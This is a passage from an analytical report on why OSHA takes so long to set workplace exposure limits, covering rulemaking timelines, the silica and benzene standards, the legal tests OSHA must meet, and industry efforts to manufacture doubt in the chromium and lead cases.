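When the study came out, Senator Tom Harkin opened a hearing on it by comparing OSHA with other agencies. By his account, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, issued a rule in a fifth of the time OSHA needed, the Department of Transportation in half the time, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in two-thirds of it. His remarks appear in the hearing record, the Senate HELP Committee's *Time Takes Its Toll* (2012). The study itself does not include this comparison. A statement by the House Education and the Workforce Committee Democrats, *New GAO Report Burdensome OSHA Regulatory Process Costs Lives*, attributes it to an earlier report by the same auditors.

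That seems to be GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), which examined 16 rules, four from each of four agencies. Rules took an average of just over one year at the Securities and Exchange Commission, just over three at the Department of Transportation, five and a half at the EPA and seven at the Food and Drug Administration. These figures support Senator Michael Enzi's reply to Harkin that OSHA was comparable to the Food and Drug Administration, an agency Harkin had not mentioned.

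Four rules per agency are too few to support a ratio. One rule on prescription drug labelling took almost 14 years, and without it the Food and Drug Administration's average drops from seven years to under five. The other agencies' starting dates were their own best estimates, whereas OSHA's came from public notices. The agencies also work under different laws. Congress gave the EPA a list of 187 hazardous air pollutants to regulate, with deadlines, and did not require it to prove first that each one was dangerous.

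Larger counts still show OSHA taking much longer than other agencies. Public Citizen's *Unsafe Delays* (2016) covers economically significant rules (roughly, those that affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year) from 1996 to 2016. It measures time from a rule's first appearance on the regulatory agenda. OSHA averaged 12 years per rule. The average for similar rules across the federal government was 2.4 years, according to Safety+Health's *Public Citizen* (2016), a magazine article on the findings. The EPA took almost four years, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016).

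OSHA's 12 years rest on only five rules, one of them silica at about 19 years. Taking silica out leaves:

(5 × 12 − 19) ÷ 4 ≈ 10 years

These five rules were all expensive, whereas the earlier study included many cheaper ones, so the comparison does not show that OSHA slowed down after 2010. Legal Planet makes a similar point about rules that begin with an advance notice, which took over four years on average across the government. The notice itself may cause delay, or agencies may issue one mainly when they expect a rule to be complicated or contentious.

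Public Citizen campaigns for stronger regulation, but the libertarian Cato Institute found similar delays. Its *What Regulatory Ossification* describes four OSHA rules that took a decade on average, compared with a typical two and a half years for significant rules at the EPA's air office. The paper argues that long delays are a problem at particular agencies, not across the federal government, and that OSHA moves slowly because it expects industry to fight almost everything it issues.

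### Silica from first evidence to compliance

Crystalline silica is a mineral found in sand, stone and concrete. Workers who cut or grind these materials can breathe in its dust, which causes lung cancer and silicosis, a scarring of the lungs. *History*, a chronology of efforts to control the dust, begins in 1700, when the physician Bernardino Ramazzini identified signs of silicosis in stonecutters. About two centuries later, Alice Hamilton, an American physician, documented the disease among granite workers. By the 1930s, granite cutters in Vermont had bargained for ventilation in their sheds.

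Most other workers had no such protection. In the early 1930s hundreds of men died of silicosis after digging a tunnel at Gauley Bridge, West Virginia, and another 1,500 reportedly developed it within two years. The Secretary of Labor, Frances Perkins, called a national conference on the disease in 1938. "We know the methods of control," she said, "let us put them in practice."

OSHA took over a silica limit from an older consensus standard in the early 1970s. In 1974 NIOSH declared that limit inadequate and recommended a lower one. OSHA agreed and published an advance notice the same year, according to Silverstein, but it did not propose a rule until 2013. Silverstein and Harkin treated 1974 as the start of the rulemaking, which would make it 42 years long. GAO used 1997, when silica first appeared on OSHA's regulatory agenda. Because the 1974 notice led to no rule, this report also counts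 from 1997, which gives 19 years.

After 1997, OSHA met several times with employers, unions and other interested groups, and in December 2003 it sent a draft to a panel of small businesses. It then took more than seven years to send a proposal to the White House. This was the longest gap in the process, although the next one drew more complaints.

The White House received the draft silica rule for review on 14 February 2011 and released it thirty months later, on 23 August 2013. The executive order governing these reviews normally allows 90 days, plus one 30-day extension, although the head of the agency that wrote the rule can ask for longer. The reviewers once went 19 months without a meeting on silica, and members of Congress wrote repeatedly, urging them to proceed.

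The rulemaking moved faster once the proposal was public. OSHA published the proposal in September 2013, heard testimony on 14 days in March and April 2014, and sent the final text to the White House in December 2015 for a second review, which took three months. It published the rule on 25 March 2016, thirty months after the proposal and nine months faster than its average for that stage. The new limit was 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air, averaged over eight hours, the same concentration NIOSH had recommended in 1974.

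Employers then had time to prepare. OSHA postponed enforcement in construction from June to September 2017, and for the first month inspectors were to take account of employers' good-faith efforts to comply. Enforcement in general industry and shipyards began in June 2018. Employers there had until June 2020 to offer medical examinations to workers exposed at or above the action level for 30 or more days a year. Companies fracturing rock for oil and gas had until June 2021 to install dust controls. (Mines have a separate silica rule, and the union federation AFL-CIO reported in 2026 that the government had indefinitely halted its enforcement, according to Common Dreams.)

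A limit already existed in 1974, so the total lag runs from NIOSH's finding that it was inadequate. For construction workers the parts are:

23 years before the successful rulemaking + 19 years of rulemaking + 1 year until enforcement = 43 years of total lag

The total is 44 years for general industry and 47 for the oil and gas companies. Rulemaking's share of the total depends heavily on the starting date used, as the figures for construction show.

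| Start of the clock | Date | Years until enforcement in construction (2017) | Share taken up by the 19-year rulemaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramazzini describes the disease | 1700 | 317 | 6% |
| National conference on silicosis | 1938 | 79 | 24% |
| NIOSH finds the existing limit inadequate | 1974 | 43 | 44% |
| International Agency for Research on Cancer lists silica as a human carcinogen | 1996 | 21 | 90% |

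More than half of the wait since 1974 fell outside the rulemaking. If OSHA had started in 1997 and finished in its average time of just under eight years, construction workers would still have waited about 32 years.

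## What a regulator must prove before a limit becomes law

OSHA spends much of a rulemaking building a case that can survive in court. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires OSHA to set whichever limit on a toxic substance best protects workers over a whole working life, "to the extent feasible". The courts have derived four main tests from that requirement and the Act's other provisions. OSHA must show that workers face a significant risk, that industry has or could develop the means to reduce it, that the affected industries can afford those means, and that substantial evidence supports each finding.

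### The four tests

Before lowering a limit, OSHA has to find a significant risk at the exposures the old limit allows. For a substance such as a carcinogen, OSHA says its staff review the studies that link exposure to disease, choose the best data and fit a statistical model to them. The model usually has to estimate risk at exposures lower than any in the data, so the staff also check how much errors in their inputs or method could change the result. If OSHA expects the rule to have an economic impact of more than $500 million, outside scientists must review the work too.

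OSHA treats one extra death per 1,000 workers over 45 years of exposure as a clearly significant risk. It isn't bound to that figure, and its formaldehyde rule suggested that a risk approaching six in a million could count. The significant-risk test can also exempt an industry. In 1985 medical experts agreed that dust in cottonseed oil mills had some of the biological activity of the dust in cotton textile mills, and all recommended medical surveillance. According to a Justice Department filing, OSHA nevertheless found too little evidence of a significant risk that lower limits could substantially reduce.

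For technological feasibility, OSHA must show that a typical firm could meet the limit in most of its operations through engineering controls and changes to working practices. A federal appeals court held in 1981 that OSHA can impose limits "never attained anywhere", provided it has substantial evidence that companies making a vigorous effort could develop the means. To show this, OSHA has to find out how every affected industry uses the substance. Officials told GAO that this was an enormous undertaking, partly because sometimes nobody has compiled a chemical's uses.

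A limit can be economically feasible even if some companies could not afford to comply, because the test is whether the industry would survive. OSHA has to estimate the likely range of costs and show that they would not threaten an industry's existence or competitive structure. Because an average for a whole sector can obscure one industry that would fail, the appeals court that struck down several hundred limits in a single 1992 ruling required findings for each industry, on technology as well as cost. In 2009 another appeals court was more flexible and accepted technological findings about an activity that many industries share.

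The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in its 1981 decision on cotton dust that OSHA does not have to show that a health standard's benefits exceed its costs. When OSHA (2006) tightened its limit on hexavalent chromium, which causes lung cancer, it calculated the extra costs and benefits of each possible limit but noted that it could not use the results to choose a limit.

Substantial evidence is what a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. This standard is well short of scientific certainty, but OSHA must still state its assumptions and explain why it rejects any significant contrary evidence, including studies the affected industry funded.

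### The first attempt to limit benzene to 1 ppm

The significant-risk test comes from OSHA's first attempt to cut the benzene limit from 10 ppm to 1 ppm. Justice Stevens recounted the history in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). By 1948 the evidence that high exposures caused serious blood disorders was strong enough for Massachusetts to set a limit of 35 ppm. The American National Standards Institute chose 10 ppm for its consensus standard in 1969, and OSHA made that figure law in 1971.

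Some experts had suspected since 1928 that benzene could also cause leukaemia, but studies showing a raised risk appeared only in the late 1960s and early 1970s. In 1974 NIOSH called the link a "distinct possibility" but left its recommended limit at 10 ppm, because every known case had followed very high exposure. By August 1976 further studies had convinced it that benzene did cause leukaemia. That October it urged OSHA to impose a 1 ppm limit as an emergency measure, although it still had no data showing how the risk varied with exposure.

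In April 1977 NIOSH sent OSHA early results from two Ohio factories that made Pliofilm, a rubber product. Workers exposed to benzene there in the 1940s had developed leukaemia at least five times as often as expected. The report wrongly suggested that they had generally breathed no more than 15 ppm. OSHA issued an emergency limit of 1 ppm, but an appeals court blocked it two days before it was to take effect.

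OSHA then proposed almost the same rule as a permanent standard. It asked for comments on whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible limit, but not on whether 10 ppm was dangerous. Under its policy for carcinogens, OSHA presumed that no exposure was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and set the limit as low as industry could manage. The limit therefore did not depend on how dangerous 10 ppm was. OSHA issued the rule in February 1978, nine months after the emergency limit.

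The evidence of harm near 10 ppm was thin. OSHA had by then conceded that the Ohio study did not show leukaemia at exposures below 25 ppm. A Dow Chemical study had found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, against an expected 0.2. The three had apparently never breathed more than 9 ppm. But Dow's researchers did not consider this proof, because all three had probably worked with other suspect chemicals and nobody in the more heavily exposed groups had died of leukaemia.

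By OSHA's figures, new equipment would cost $266 million and the rule would reduce exposure for about 35,000 workers. An industry witness calculated that the rule would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years. OSHA rejected that estimate but offered none of its own, saying the benefits were impossible to quantify precisely but "likely to be appreciable".

### What the Supreme Court required

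The Court struck down the limit in July 1980 by five votes to four. No opinion had majority support for all its reasoning, and *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, a law-review comment on the case, called the result "lengthy and confusing". Stevens wrote the main opinion, which three other justices joined in whole or in large part.

Justice Stevens based his argument on the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which defines a standard as something "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to make workplaces safe. He reasoned that OSHA must find a workplace unsafe before it can set a standard, and that a workplace can be safe without being free of all risk, just as few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe. OSHA therefore had to show that long-term exposure to 10 ppm of benzene more likely than not posed a significant risk. The same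 requirement applies to all permanent OSHA standards, so a permanent rule on robots would have to meet it too.

OSHA objected that this burden of proof would force it to wait for workers to die. Stevens replied that it could use cautious assumptions about carcinogens, as long as reputable scientific thinking supported them. He worried more that OSHA's policy would let it impose enormous costs for each of the thousands of known or suspected carcinogens used in industry, perhaps with little benefit.

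Stevens gave two examples to illustrate what he meant by significant. If a drink of chlorinated water carried a one-in-a-billion chance of death from cancer, the risk clearly would not be significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2 per cent benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well want to reduce it. Stevens said the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket" and left OSHA to decide where to draw the line between these two risks, which differ by a factor of a million.

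OSHA might have met this test with its opponents' own figures. The industry witness's two deaths every six years came from a workforce of about 30,000. Over a 45-year working life, that would be:

(2 ÷ 6) × 45 = 15 deaths

15 ÷ 30,000 = 0.5 deaths per 1,000 workers

That is half the risk in Stevens's petrol example. It was the witness's upper estimate, but it averaged the risk across a workforce whose exposures were often far below 10 ppm. Someone who spent a career at the legal limit would have faced a higher risk. The Court did not decide whether such evidence would have been enough. Stevens wrote that OSHA "did not even attempt to carry its burden of proof".

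### A worked risk estimate

OSHA now estimates the risk to someone who spends 45 years at the limit. To see how this works, assume that each ppm-year of benzene (a year at an average of 1 ppm) causes 0.2 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and that the risk rises in a straight line. The number of deaths is then the slope multiplied by the concentration and the years:

0.2 × 10 ppm × 45 years = 90 deaths per 1,000 workers

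0.2 × 1 ppm × 45 years = 9 deaths per 1,000 workers

0.2 × 0.1 ppm × 45 years = 0.9 deaths per 1,000 workers

The slope is only an assumption, but its result for the present limit is close to OSHA's own. Mirer (2016), in *More Lessons from Early Warnings*, reports that OSHA's 1987 analysis predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers at 1 ppm. The limit therefore leaves roughly ten times the risk that OSHA calls clearly significant. OSHA stopped at 1 ppm because of feasibility. Feasibility also limited how far OSHA lowered exposure to hexavalent chromium. OSHA estimated that its old limit allowed 100 to 350 extra lung cancers per 1,000 workers, and that the new one would cut this to below 50, which it still called clearly significant.

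Mirer was director of safety and health at the United Auto Workers when OSHA was writing the 1987 rule. He argues that the law's tests would lead to NIOSH's 0.1 ppm if politics did not interfere. The last line of the calculation, just under one death per 1,000, fits his view on risk. But the tests also cover feasibility, and a risk estimate cannot show that refineries and tyre factories could reach 0.1 ppm.

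Whether risk rises in a straight line with exposure matters as much as how steeply it rises. *Benzene and leukemia. An epidemiologic risk assessment* (1987) followed workers in the Ohio rubber industry and grouped them by total benzene exposure.

| Total exposure, ppm-years | Equivalent average over 40 years | Leukaemia deaths compared with the number expected |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | Under 1 ppm | 1.1 times |
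| 40–199 | 1 to 5 ppm | 3.2 times |
| 200–399 | 5 to 10 ppm | 11.9 times |
| 400 or more | 10 ppm or more | 66.4 times |

The risk here rises much faster than exposure. If it follows such a curve, extrapolating in a straight line from the heavily exposed workers overstates the danger at 1 ppm. Still, the study gave OSHA evidence it had lacked in 1978 that a working life at 10 ppm greatly raised the risk of leukaemia and that a lower limit would reduce it.

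### The 1987 rule and the cost of waiting

OSHA started again in 1983. By 1986 the danger was no longer in dispute, as the D.C. Circuit noted when it ruled on a union petition (*In re United Steelworkers of America, AFL-CIO-CLC*). The new rule took effect on 10 December 1987. It set the same 1 ppm limit as the February 1978 rule, but this time OSHA had found a significant risk and estimated its size.

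A study from the Mount Sinai School of Medicine, *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation*, estimates that exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987 will eventually cause between 30 and 490 extra leukaemia deaths. The range is wide partly because the three studies behind it found different levels of risk. The estimate also assumes that risk is proportional to exposure, and a curve like the one in the Ohio data would probably give a lower figure. Even 30 deaths is a substantial harm from a delay that left the limit unchanged.

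The Court's share of that delay is harder to determine, because the ruling left OSHA free to try again at once, but OSHA took three years to announce a new attempt. The scrutiny also served a purpose. The emergency limit had rested on a serious mistake about what the Ohio workers had breathed, and OSHA corrected its position only after the first legal challenge.

### Three explanations of slow rules

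Legal scholars often blame slow rulemaking on "ossification", the gradual buildup of procedural requirements. In a 1992 article, *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, the law professor Thomas McGarity argued that presidents, Congress and the courts had each asked agencies for more analysis, often for good reasons, and that the combined demands made rulemaking very laborious. Agencies therefore avoided starting rules, hesitated to revise old ones and turned to informal guidance. Judicial review made this worse, because an agency cannot know which objection will persuade a court and so has to prepare for all of them.

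Some of GAO's interviews fit this account. Officials said the benzene ruling had in effect imposed a standard of medical and scientific certainty, although Stevens had expressly written that OSHA needed nothing close to certainty. Several outside experts described a culture of trying to make rules lawsuit-proof, but OSHA officials denied that they generally aimed for "bulletproof" rules.

John Mendeloff, a policy scholar, put more of the blame on strictness. In *The Dilemma of Toxic Substance Regulation* (1988), he argued that OSHA overregulates a few hazards and therefore underregulates the rest. The last reductions in exposure tend to be the most expensive, so the strictest feasible limit gives companies a strong reason to fight it. OSHA then needs a stronger case for each rule and finishes fewer of them. Mendeloff thought workers would be better off with more limits that were each less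 strict.

OSHA's 1978 benzene rule set one limit for every industry, largely for administrative convenience, although the cost per worker varied widely. More than two-thirds of the workers who stood to benefit were in rubber manufacturing, where the first year's costs came to about $1,390 per worker. In refineries that produced benzene, the cost was about $82,000 for each of 300 workers. A looser limit for refineries would have avoided that very high cost per worker while affecting few people, although refineries accounted for less than a tenth of the rule's equipment costs. It might not have prevented a court challenge, because rubber manufacturers also opposed the rule in court, despite their lower costs, in a case led by the oil industry's trade association.

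Mendeloff's proposal to set moderate limits in bulk also has a legal problem. OSHA has to prove significant risk for each substance, whether the limit is strict or moderate, and the 1992 ruling struck down its attempt to change many limits at once with less analysis of each. The proposal would probably require Congress to change the law.

Others, according to GAO, defend the slowness as deliberate care, because the process has to balance protection for workers against the burden on employers. Chief Justice Burger argued similarly in the benzene case, writing that "perfect safety is a chimera". The mistaken Ohio figures are good evidence for this position. But the need for care cannot explain the time a rule spends waiting for staff. In the late 1990s OSHA assigned nearly 50 people from its standards office, half its economists and seven or eight lawyers to the ergonomics rule, instead of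 the usual team of about five. This delayed work on several other rules without improving them.

### Testing the explanations

GAO's decade averages for how long rules took fell in the 2000s, even though Congress had added new requirements in 1996 and 2000. If procedure had accumulated steadily and been the main cause of delay, rules should have become steadily slower.

This is weaker evidence against ossification than it looks. GAO's count begins after the benzene ruling, so it cannot show a one-time sharp slowdown around 1980, and OSHA did complete some of its major health rules of the 1970s more quickly. If McGarity is right, agencies will also attempt fewer rules, and OSHA finished far fewer after 2000.

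In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee analysed rules from across the federal government and found that procedural requirements did not generally cause long delays, and that some were associated with faster rulemaking. Their 2012 study of the Interior Department from 1950 to 1990 found that the department could still issue many rules fairly quickly. These results are strong evidence against the idea that rulemaking has stalled across the whole government. They are weaker evidence about OSHA, because its few expensive and bitterly contested health rules hardly affect an average that includes thousands of routine ones.

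After 1980, OSHA had to prove significant risk and feasibility for every new exposure limit, but some rules took much longer than others. By GAO's dates, the rule on ethylene oxide, a sterilising gas, took 2.4 years, formaldehyde 3.4, cadmium 5.2 and butadiene 12.8. The legal tests slow every rule, but they cannot alone explain a fivefold difference. The rest must come from things that vary between rules, such as the number of industries involved, the quality of the data, the strength of the opposition, and whether OSHA's leaders keep staff assigned to the rule.

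### Deference and deregulation since 2024

In June 2024 the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended a 40-year-old doctrine under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges must now decide for themselves what the law means.

This probably changes little for an ordinary exposure limit. Courts still review OSHA's factual findings for substantial evidence, and the significant-risk test dates from 1980, when the Court rejected OSHA's reading of its own Act four years before the doctrine existed. The ruling matters more if OSHA wants to use its powers in ways no court has approved, because it can no longer expect courts to defer to its reading of the Act.

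Executive Order 14192, which President Trump signed in January 2025, affects OSHA more directly. It requires agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose or issue a new one. The order doesn't add to the four legal tests that OSHA must satisfy in court for a new limit, but it makes starting a rule less attractive.

OSHA's *Deregulatory Rulemaking* page lists 24 proposals that the agency published on 1 July 2025 in line with the order. Sixteen would amend standards for particular substances or groups of substances, including benzene, asbestos and lead. These mainly concern respirators, and OSHA's summaries mention no change to an exposure limit. The benzene proposal restates the significant-risk test and relies on OSHA's 1987 finding.

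The test can also help OSHA remove a rule. Its proposal to drop minimum lighting levels on construction sites rests on a finding that they do not significantly reduce workers' risk, according to *Overview of OSHA's Deregulatory Initiative*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith. But the Act requires notice and a chance to comment before OSHA revokes a standard, as it does before OSHA issues one, so deregulation also takes time. Sabitoni's *OSHA's Deregulatory Agenda Faces Pushback from Its Own Committee* (July 2026) reported resistance from within the agency's advisory structure. One of the 24 proposals would end medical evaluations for workers who use certain respirators. It was still a proposal in late October, almost sixteen months after OSHA published it, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Respiratory Protection in Transition* (2026).

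## Scientific uncertainty and manufactured doubt

Companies hold much of the evidence that OSHA needs to justify a limit, such as what their workers breathe and how many fall ill. Some gaps in the evidence are genuine, but others exist because a company withheld results or paid someone to make a clear result look doubtful, tactics that critics call manufacturing doubt. It is hard to measure how much of the delay across a whole set of rules came from ignorance and how much from obstruction, so the best evidence comes from single cases in which company documents later became public.

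### Why low exposures are hard to judge

If ten workers at a factory would normally die of lung cancer, and exposure at the legal limit adds two more deaths, the factory's figures would be weak evidence of a hazard, because chance alone would produce 12 or more deaths about three times in ten. If researchers pooled ten such factories, they would be comparing 120 deaths with an expected 100, and chance would produce a gap that large only about three times in a hundred. A study of one factory can therefore miss a risk that a study of ten could detect.

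For most chemicals, nobody had done such studies. *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (Castleman and Ziem, 1988) cites a German review of the evidence behind 150 workplace limits. The review found that fewer than one in ten rested on sufficient animal tests and experience in industry.

Early results can also be wrong, as when NIOSH understated how much benzene the Ohio workers had breathed. Errors can falsely reassure, too. In 1986, ACGIH's published justification for its benzene limit still cited an unpublished 1975 Dow study as showing no excess deaths, although a later analysis had found excess leukaemia among the same workers.

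### The chromium studies

By 1951, researchers had linked hexavalent chromium, which is used in chrome plating and pigments, to lung cancer in workers. OSHA's limit of 52 µg/m³ came from a 1943 recommendation meant to prevent holes in the lining of the nose. In 1993 Public Citizen and a union petitioned for a limit of 0.25 µg/m³. *Selected science* (Michaels, Monforton and Lurie, 2006) uses documents from a bankruptcy case to reconstruct the industry's response. One of the three worked for Public Citizen, so the account comes from one side of the dispute, but it quotes the industry's own papers.

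The clearest case of withholding is an industry-commissioned study of four plants with relatively low exposures, two in the United States and two in Germany. The consultants planned to pool data from the plants because earlier studies had been too small. In their final report, delivered in September 2002, they estimated that workers whose exposure averaged between 1.2 and 5.8 µg/m³ had about five times the odds of dying of lung cancer compared with the least exposed workers. The estimate was imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 16, but even the lower bound indicated a higher risk.

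In October 2004 OSHA proposed a limit of 1 µg/m³ and asked for data on workers with low exposures. Industry representatives criticised the agency at its hearings for relying on data from heavily exposed workers, but did not hand over the four-plant study. The consultants published the results from the American plants separately, reporting only three lung cancer deaths and no sign of extra risk. They sent OSHA the German results in October 2005, after the agency had stopped accepting evidence. By then they had merged the middle exposure group with the lowest, so only the most heavily exposed workers appeared to be in danger.

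The consultants replied that a journal had rejected the German paper, and that the German plants had measured chromium in urine while the American plants had measured it in air. Despite this difference, the consultants had combined data from the plants in 2002.

The industry also paid for reanalyses of a study it did not control. EPA-funded researchers had followed more than 2,300 workers from a Baltimore chromate plant, using 70,000 air measurements and smoking histories for 93 per cent of the workers. They found a raised risk of lung cancer at exposures just above the limit in the petition. In 1996, four years before the study appeared, the industry's consultants had proposed obtaining its raw data "to forestall" OSHA's rulemaking. After publication, consultants produced one critique based on a workforce simulated from the study's summary statistics and another based on the raw data. Neither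 appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and OSHA rejected most of the criticisms after extensive analysis. Reanalysis is a normal part of science and can expose serious mistakes, but here the consultants had decided its purpose before the study was published.

These tactics explain only part of the delay. In 1976, twenty years before that meeting, OSHA announced plans to lower the limit, and in 1994 its head acknowledged "clear evidence" of excess lung cancer. It still proposed nothing until a court ordered it to finish a rule. Michaels and colleagues gave OSHA the four-plant report in June 2005, before it issued the rule in 2006. OSHA nevertheless chose a limit of 5 µg/m³, which falls within the study's middle exposure group. According to the Center for Public Integrity, OSHA feared that some firms could not afford to reach 1 µg/m³.

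### The fight over the lead standard

Lead can damage the nerves, kidneys and blood. At OSHA's hearings in 1977, the lead industry argued that there was a safe threshold and that no persuasive evidence showed even slight poisoning in workers with less than 80 µg of lead per 100 g of blood. Robert Kehoe, the most prominent researcher on lead poisoning and a consultant to the industry, had long defended the 80 µg threshold. *Scientists, Engineers, and the Burdens of Occupational Exposure*, a history of the lead standard, recounts that NIOSH had also accepted it in its first report on lead, which drew heavily on industry-sponsored research. By 1975, NIOSH had lowered its threshold to 60 µg.

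Much of the disagreement was about what counts as harm. Michael Williams, a British doctor who advised two battery plants, testified that in 50,000 routine examinations he had seen two or three cases of anaemia, all in workers above 80 µg, and no other lead poisoning. OSHA worried about subtler changes, such as slower nerve signals and reduced kidney function, which can occur in someone who feels well. Williams regarded the changes in nerves and blood as unimportant or the body's successful adjustment to lead. Someone could honestly hold that view, but his examinations could not show that the changes were harmless.

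The industry also wanted more evidence before OSHA acted. "It is wrong to demand action in advance of facts," Williams told the hearing. Jerome Cole of the Lead Industries Association conceded that few if any major parts of the industry met the existing limit of 200 µg/m³. He concluded that nobody knew how much complying with that limit would improve health. The industry's failure to comply thus became an argument against a stricter limit, much as poor compliance had made the old beryllium limit hard to criticise.

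Some of the caution came from scientists with no stake in the industry. NIOSH declined to support a blood level below 60 µg. *Scientists, Engineers, and the Burdens of Occupational Exposure* recounts that the agency thought a lower level would rely too heavily on a few observations that other researchers had not confirmed.

None of this held up the rule for long. OSHA proposed an air limit of 100 µg/m³ in 1975 and issued one of 50 µg/m³ in November 1978, after its new head, Eula Bingham, pushed for more protection. An appeals court upheld nearly all of the rule in 1980. OSHA could therefore complete a rule in about three years despite strong opposition, disputed science and a demanding limit, at least before the Supreme Court's benzene decision.

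The industry was partly right about feasibility. Its engineering witness, Knowlton Caplan, had said that some smelters could not reach 100 µg/m³ and might not even reach 200. A 1983 study for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found that smelters had still not met the old limit of 200, and OSHA's staff came to doubt that engineering controls would achieve 50 µg/m³.

Workers still benefited. Before OSHA's rule, 16 per cent of workers in smelters that recycled lead had more than 80 µg of lead per 100 g of blood, and afterwards almost none did. Employers had to move workers with high blood lead away from exposure without cutting their pay, and *Scientists, Engineers, and the Burdens of Occupational Exposure* reports that this expense gave employers a strong incentive to clean up. The study attributed between 30 and 50 per cent of the fall in blood lead to EPA regulations rather than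 to OSHA's rule.

Predictions of ruinous cost have often been wrong in other industries. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the Office of Technology Assessment found in 1995 that even OSHA usually overestimated what its rules would cost. The cotton dust rule cost less than a third of OSHA's estimate.

Scientific doubt explains little of the delay in updating the lead limit since then. The American Public Health Association's policy statement *Strengthening the Occupational Health and Safety Administration Standards for Inorganic Lead* (2018) concludes that workers' blood lead should not exceed 5 µg per decilitre, a unit nearly equivalent to the older µg per 100 g. In 2022 OSHA acknowledged extensive research showing harm well below the blood lead levels at which its rules require employers to remove a worker from exposure. Safe at Work CA's *Cal/OSHA Updates Lead Regulations for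 2025* reports that California cut its own air limit to 10 µg/m³ from January 2025. In September 2025 OSHA dropped from its agenda a plan to revise the removal levels, according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025).

### Company influence on threshold limit values

Companies could also supply evidence to the ACGIH committee that wrote TLVs, and so influence a limit before any regulator took it up. This influence mattered more after 1970, when nearly all of the committee's 1968 list became federal law.

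Castleman and Ziem reviewed the committee's published justifications as of 1986. For 104 substances, more than a sixth of the list, the committee had relied heavily on unpublished communications from companies, and for 15 of these it had no other evidence. Castleman and Ziem could find written copies of far less than half of these communications, so outsiders could not check most of them. They used their own judgment to decide which communications had been important, and acknowledged that other experts would produce slightly different lists.

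Staff from the chemical companies Dow and DuPont also worked on the committee. Its minutes from 1972 to 1976 show that they had primary responsibility for reviewing the evidence on major products made by their own employers. Hervey Elkins, a Massachusetts health official and longtime member, complained in 1975 that industry representatives often recommended limits well above the levels at which their own plants took action.

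The limits for two lead compounds added to petrol show how little evidence could be enough to raise an exposure limit. In 1967 Kehoe wrote confidentially to the committee's chairman, Herbert Stokinger, urging him to drop the limits. Kehoe said he would not risk exposing workers to the level they allowed. The committee kept limits for both compounds and asked manufacturers for data. On 1 April 1968 a DuPont employee reported, apparently by telephone, that workers exposed above the limits had close to normal amounts of lead in their urine. The committee met over the next two days and decided to raise one limit by a third and double the other.

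The committee had a good reason to ask companies for evidence. Government scientists had little access to factories before the 1970s, and Stokinger described the chemical industry's contribution of data on new substances as "pathetic". Without company data, many substances would probably have had no limit at all. But even accurate data can mislead if companies supply them selectively. *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists* (Castleman and Ziem, 1994) quotes a 1966 DuPont memo that calls reporting data to the committee particularly important where the company thought a TLV was too low.

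### Chrysotile and the point at which to act

Scientists can delay a rule without hiding anything. In *When will we have enough evidence to require improvements at the workplace?*, an editorial in the *Scandinavian Journal of Work, Environment & Health*, Burdorf (2024) blames some delays on deliberate industry strategy and others on researchers who hesitate too long over how to interpret their results. His example of hesitation is the dispute in the 1980s and 1990s over chrysotile, the most widely used type of asbestos. Some argued that chrysotile was safe and that the danger came from other types, especially crocidolite. Burdorf says this argument delayed the ban on asbestos, though he does not estimate by how long.

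The argument started from the fact that crocidolite is a more potent cause of mesothelioma than chrysotile. In 1980 ACGIH set its TLV at 0.2 fibres per cubic centimetre for crocidolite and 2 for chrysotile. But chrysotile also causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, so the difference could justify acting on crocidolite first, but not leaving chrysotile alone. OSHA's 1986 limit of 0.2 applied to every type of asbestos.

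Companies also had an interest in the outcome. *Fighting Toxic Ignorance*, a history of workers' right to know about hazards, describes how the industry created the Asbestos Information Association in 1970, in anticipation of federal rules, and used it to run a public relations campaign playing down the risks. A scientist's honest caution about chrysotile would have helped that campaign, so it is difficult to say how much of the delay came from scientific caution and how much from the industry's campaign.

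Burdorf thinks researchers sometimes ask for the wrong kind of proof. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign people by chance to receive a measure or not, which is rarely practical across a whole workplace. He argues that regulators would never have banned asbestos if they had insisted on such trials. He says there are no golden rules for deciding when the evidence is sufficient, and quotes the statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who said in 1965 that all scientific work is incomplete but that this does not entitle people to ignore what they already know. Hill's point is a good answer to anyone who demands certainty, but it would not have settled the lead dispute, in which NIOSH and OSHA's own witnesses disagreed about how far to trust a few unconfirmed findings.

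### Early warnings and false alarms

The European Environment Agency has collected cases in which governments waited too long to act. The first volume of its *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, contained 14 case studies, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. A second volume in 2013 added 20 more, according to UN-SPIDER's *Early Warning*. The editors of the first volume chose hazards that had turned out to be real, so their cases cannot show how often early warnings prove correct. They invited industry representatives to submit examples of unnecessary precaution but received no suitable ones.

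Hansen and Tickner looked for such examples themselves in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume. They found 88 cases that critics had described as overregulation and compared each with later scientific reviews. About a third involved real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. Most of the rest were alarms that had led to no regulation, claims that considered only one of several dangers, or cases where reducing one risk might have increased another. Only four, none of them a workplace exposure limit, proved to be false alarms: a mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiating food, and a response to a maize disease that did not return.

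The proportion depends on how one treats the unsettled cases. Taking a third of 88 as 29:

4 false alarms ÷ 88 alleged cases = 4.5%

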